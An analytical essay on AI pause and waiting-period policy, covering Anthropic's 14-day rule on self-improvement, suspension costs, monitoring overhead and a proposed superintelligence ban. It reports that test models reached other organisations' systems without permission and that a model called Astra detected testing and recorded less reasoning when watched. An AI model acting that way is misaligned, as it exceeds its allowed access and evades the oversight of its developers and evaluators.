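Amodei is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model helps build a better model, which then helps build an even better one. He thinks present models cannot build a successor without people but may soon be able to. Anthropic therefore now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve future ones. The rule exempts safety work, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan news site Freedom Bunker. Amodei wants Congress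 to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Anthropic's rule limits one use of a model. The company could train a model of any size and sell it on the first day, as long as it didn't use the model in its own capabilities research for two weeks.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how fast a developer can build each generation. The table shows how many generations a developer could build in a year if it could not start on the next model until the newest one was allowed to help.

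| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference to a developer that takes four months to produce each generation, but it would make a large difference if AI cut that time to a few days. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

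The effect is smaller than the table suggests, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, 14 days of work with the previous model achieves as much as seven days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays research by only seven days.

Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports his view. A developer that builds each generation in five days and waits 60 days would still produce nearly twice as many generations a year as one that takes 120 days to build each and doesn't wait. Each generation could also be a bigger step than before.

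The definitions matter too, because a developer might release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them advances the frontier. The exemption for safety work is sensible, since a new model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws or guarding the company's systems. But training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and the developer would decide whether that training counted as safety work.

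Some evidence suggests that AI self-improvement has begun to matter. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a newsletter article by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes both statements.

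Sceptics quoted there point out that Anthropic redacted much of METR's data, and that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If compute explains most of the acceleration, a waiting period would slow Anthropic less than a limit on the size of its training runs would.

### The June suspension

The June order under export law cut customers off from two of Anthropic's models but left the company free to train their successors.

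An order like this makes sense when the danger comes from customers, such as someone using a model to plan a cyberattack. It does nothing about a model that escapes during a test, and it immediately disrupts every customer of the suspended model. Even so, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the suspension began. Some customers may have used its older models for three weeks, which would be harder if an order covered those too.

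### Where the incidents happened

In the summer's best-known incidents, models under test reached other organisations' systems without permission, according to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic's three cases began in test environments run by outside firms, and Meta's followed a mistake in setting up a test. OpenAI's September incident happened during training, and none of the incidents began with a customer's request.

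This record may be lopsided, because the companies searched their own tests most thoroughly. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs to find its three cases, and nobody has searched customers' use of AI in the same way. Anthropic's pause on releases also shows that it considers misuse by customers a serious risk.

A training cap would have prevented these incidents only if it had been low enough to stop developers from making the models. Once a model exists, the relevant safeguards are secure test environments, monitoring and limits on internal use. These extend well beyond training, but they still apply to a handful of companies and don't restrict ordinary users.

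Tests before release are also becoming less reliable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The evaluators told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The August pause had therefore given OpenAI time to improve its security but had not established whether Astra was safe, which mattered most for release.

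### What the pauses cost

Neither company has published a figure for lost revenue. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's 30 November essay that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. All three statements make the companies look good, though they are plausible.

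The new safeguards may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that would leave five-sixths of them for the work itself, equivalent to stopping it for two months every year, while OpenAI's two pauses together lasted about 25 days. The comparison is rough because the pauses covered different work and the compute needed for monitoring varies a lot.

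Releasing its next model six weeks later would cost Anthropic roughly $1.6 billion in revenue. This estimate assumes that the model would add 20% to the company's third-quarter revenue of about $1.3 billion a week, about as much as new models helped add to OpenAI's annualised revenue in July. Anthropic could offset part of the loss by using some of the idle chips during the delay to serve customers it had been unable to supply.

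That cost would appear only in 2027, when customers would otherwise have had the new model, so current revenue can't show whether the delay cost little. The pause on releases could reduce revenue sooner. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and customers who wanted the newest model could switch to one of those.

Investors did not seem alarmed when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, after falling below their $83 offering price the week before. The rise may have had another cause, and a few hours of trading is weak evidence. But Anthropic had told investors that its success depended on developing the most capable models, so a sharp fall would not have been surprising.

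### Whether voluntary pauses are enough

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to win its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing what standards other developers follow. A legal limit would help with both problems, if someone could check that everybody was obeying it.

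A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office claimed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken no "meaningful steps" to keep earlier promises to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. This was too harsh on OpenAI, which had already announced its August pause. Still, OpenAI had decided for itself when to stop, when to restart and how much to disclose.

In his second essay, Amodei calls for more than voluntary action. Besides the waiting period, he wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before advancing further. He would let regulators block training and internal deployment as well as release.

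Mowshowitz supports much of this but worries that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and meant little. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more basic objection: nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with an official endorsement. The evaluators' uncertainty about Astra somewhat supports this argument.

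Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that Anthropic will fight for the proposals in Amodei's essay, since the only federal bill the company had promoted was its own weaker draft. He suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### The call for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stronger bill in early September and unveiled it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the rules could face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

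Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised AI's potential for medicine. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would submit their plans to the agency before starting and get its approval before public deployment. The pause would affect a small part of the industry if the law defined "advanced" narrowly.

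The permanent ban could reach much further. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that models already on sale meet this definition. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. The agency could supervise the removal of a dangerous ability instead of withdrawing the model, but nobody has shown how to reliably remove the ability to deceive. Depending on how officials read these definitions, the ban could take away tools that customers use now, which the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic did not do.

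Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances in the next Congress, though President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI.

Amodei opposes even a temporary general pause. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states does not apply to a pause that includes China, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support one.

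Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. On that view, even a short pause is useful if it leaves a company better able to carry out a longer one. OpenAI's August pause probably had that effect, since the company emerged with stronger isolation and a monitoring system that can lead staff to halt a run.

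### Incumbents and rivals abroad

Other critics think Amodei's plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says that rules only frontier companies can afford to follow would end up being written by those companies and would shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI with human interests without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

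The charge of favouring incumbents is weaker for the waiting period than for audits and licences, because the wait applies only to a company whose new model advances the frontier. A start-up behind the leaders could use that time to catch up. The pauses so far have also helped competitors more than the companies that paused.

The concern about rivals abroad is harder to answer. *Iron Makes Iron* agrees that people must stay in control of AI development, but argues that fear of self-improvement could lead to rules that ignore the harm they would do to economic growth and national security. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

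Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by six to twelve months. Two successive waits of 90 days would use up six months of that lead if Chinese developers did not wait and American developers made no progress during the waits. In practice, American developers would keep working with their older models, so the loss would be smaller. Amodei would also try to preserve the lead by tightening controls on chips, and he supports three bills to do this. If those controls failed, Congress would have to choose between shortening the wait and letting the lead shrink.
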